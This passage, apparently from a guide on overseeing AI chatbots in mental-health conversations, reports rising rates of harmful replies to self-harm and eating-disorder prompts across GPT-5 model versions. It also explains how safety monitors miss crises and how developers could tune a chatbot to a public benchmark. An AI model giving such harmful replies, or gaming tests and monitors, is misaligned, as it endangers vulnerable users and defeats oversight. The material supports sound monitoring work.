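An assistant's behavior can change substantially when its model is updated, so earlier test results may no longer apply. Stamatis and colleagues put the same 30 prompts on self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse to three successive OpenAI models, 100 times each. Their AI judge rated 20% of GPT-5's first answers harmful, 52% of GPT-5.1's and 43% of GPT-5.2's. A company that had tested its arrangement with GPT-5 and then switched to GPT-5.1 would have had more than twice as many harmful replies to catch with the same monitor. All three models scored 100% on an easier set of blatantly unsafe requests, so that test would not have revealed the change.

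The company should also recheck the monitor after any change to it, including a new prompt, threshold or set of instructions for reviewers. It can run the old and new versions side by side on the same conversations for a week or so. Reviewers then need to read only the conversations that one version flagged and the other didn't. This shows what the change gained and lost, but not which cases both versions miss.

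The company also needs a fixed set of hard test cases to compare results over time, and a fresh set that the monitor's builders haven't seen. Belli and colleagues acknowledge that developers could tune a chatbot to VERA-MH's public profiles, even though every conversation is new. Outsiders are the best people to write the fresh set. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a 2026 workshop on AI and suicide prevention where participants broadly agreed that it was not enough for companies to measure their own systems against their own standards.

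### Signs of failure

Between tests, the company should track what share of alerts turn out to be real and how long alerts wait for review, with separate figures for danger and conduct. For waiting times, the slowest tenth matters more than the median, because the median can be ten minutes even when some alerts sat unread all night.

| Arrangement | Warning sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Single alarm | Reviewers dismiss a growing share of alerts | Minor faults and false alarms are crowding out the crises |
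| One reader with two outputs | Complaints reveal crises in conversations where both scores were low | The model misread the user, and so misjudged the reply too |
| Two separate monitors | Policy reviewers keep finding people in danger whom the clinicians never heard about | The danger monitor is missing them, or the two teams aren't passing on cases |
| Cascade | All the known conduct faults come from conversations with a danger alert | The conduct check never reads anything else |

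A rising share of dismissed alerts has several possible causes. If real crises became half as common, the share of real alerts in the ChatGPT example would fall from 16% to about 8.5%, even if the monitor worked as well as before. Tired reviewers could also be dismissing real cases. Planted cases help to tell these causes apart. If reviewers still recognise nearly all of them, the extra dismissals are probably correct, and the company should look at the monitor or its threshold. If they dismiss planted crises as well, raising the threshold won't be enough.

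When the company learns of a crisis from a complaint, a relative or the news, it should check whether the monitor had flagged it. Flagging 12 of 20 such cases would suggest a sensitivity of around 60%. The true figure may well be higher, since people have more reason to complain when nobody helped them, but if the monitor misses several crises in a row, the company should immediately search for similar cases.

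The cascade's warning sign is that bad replies turn up only in conversations with users in danger. This sign is the easiest to misread, because managers may conclude that the assistant behaves well with everyone else when nobody has checked. A company that runs a cascade therefore shouldn't cut the random sample to save money.
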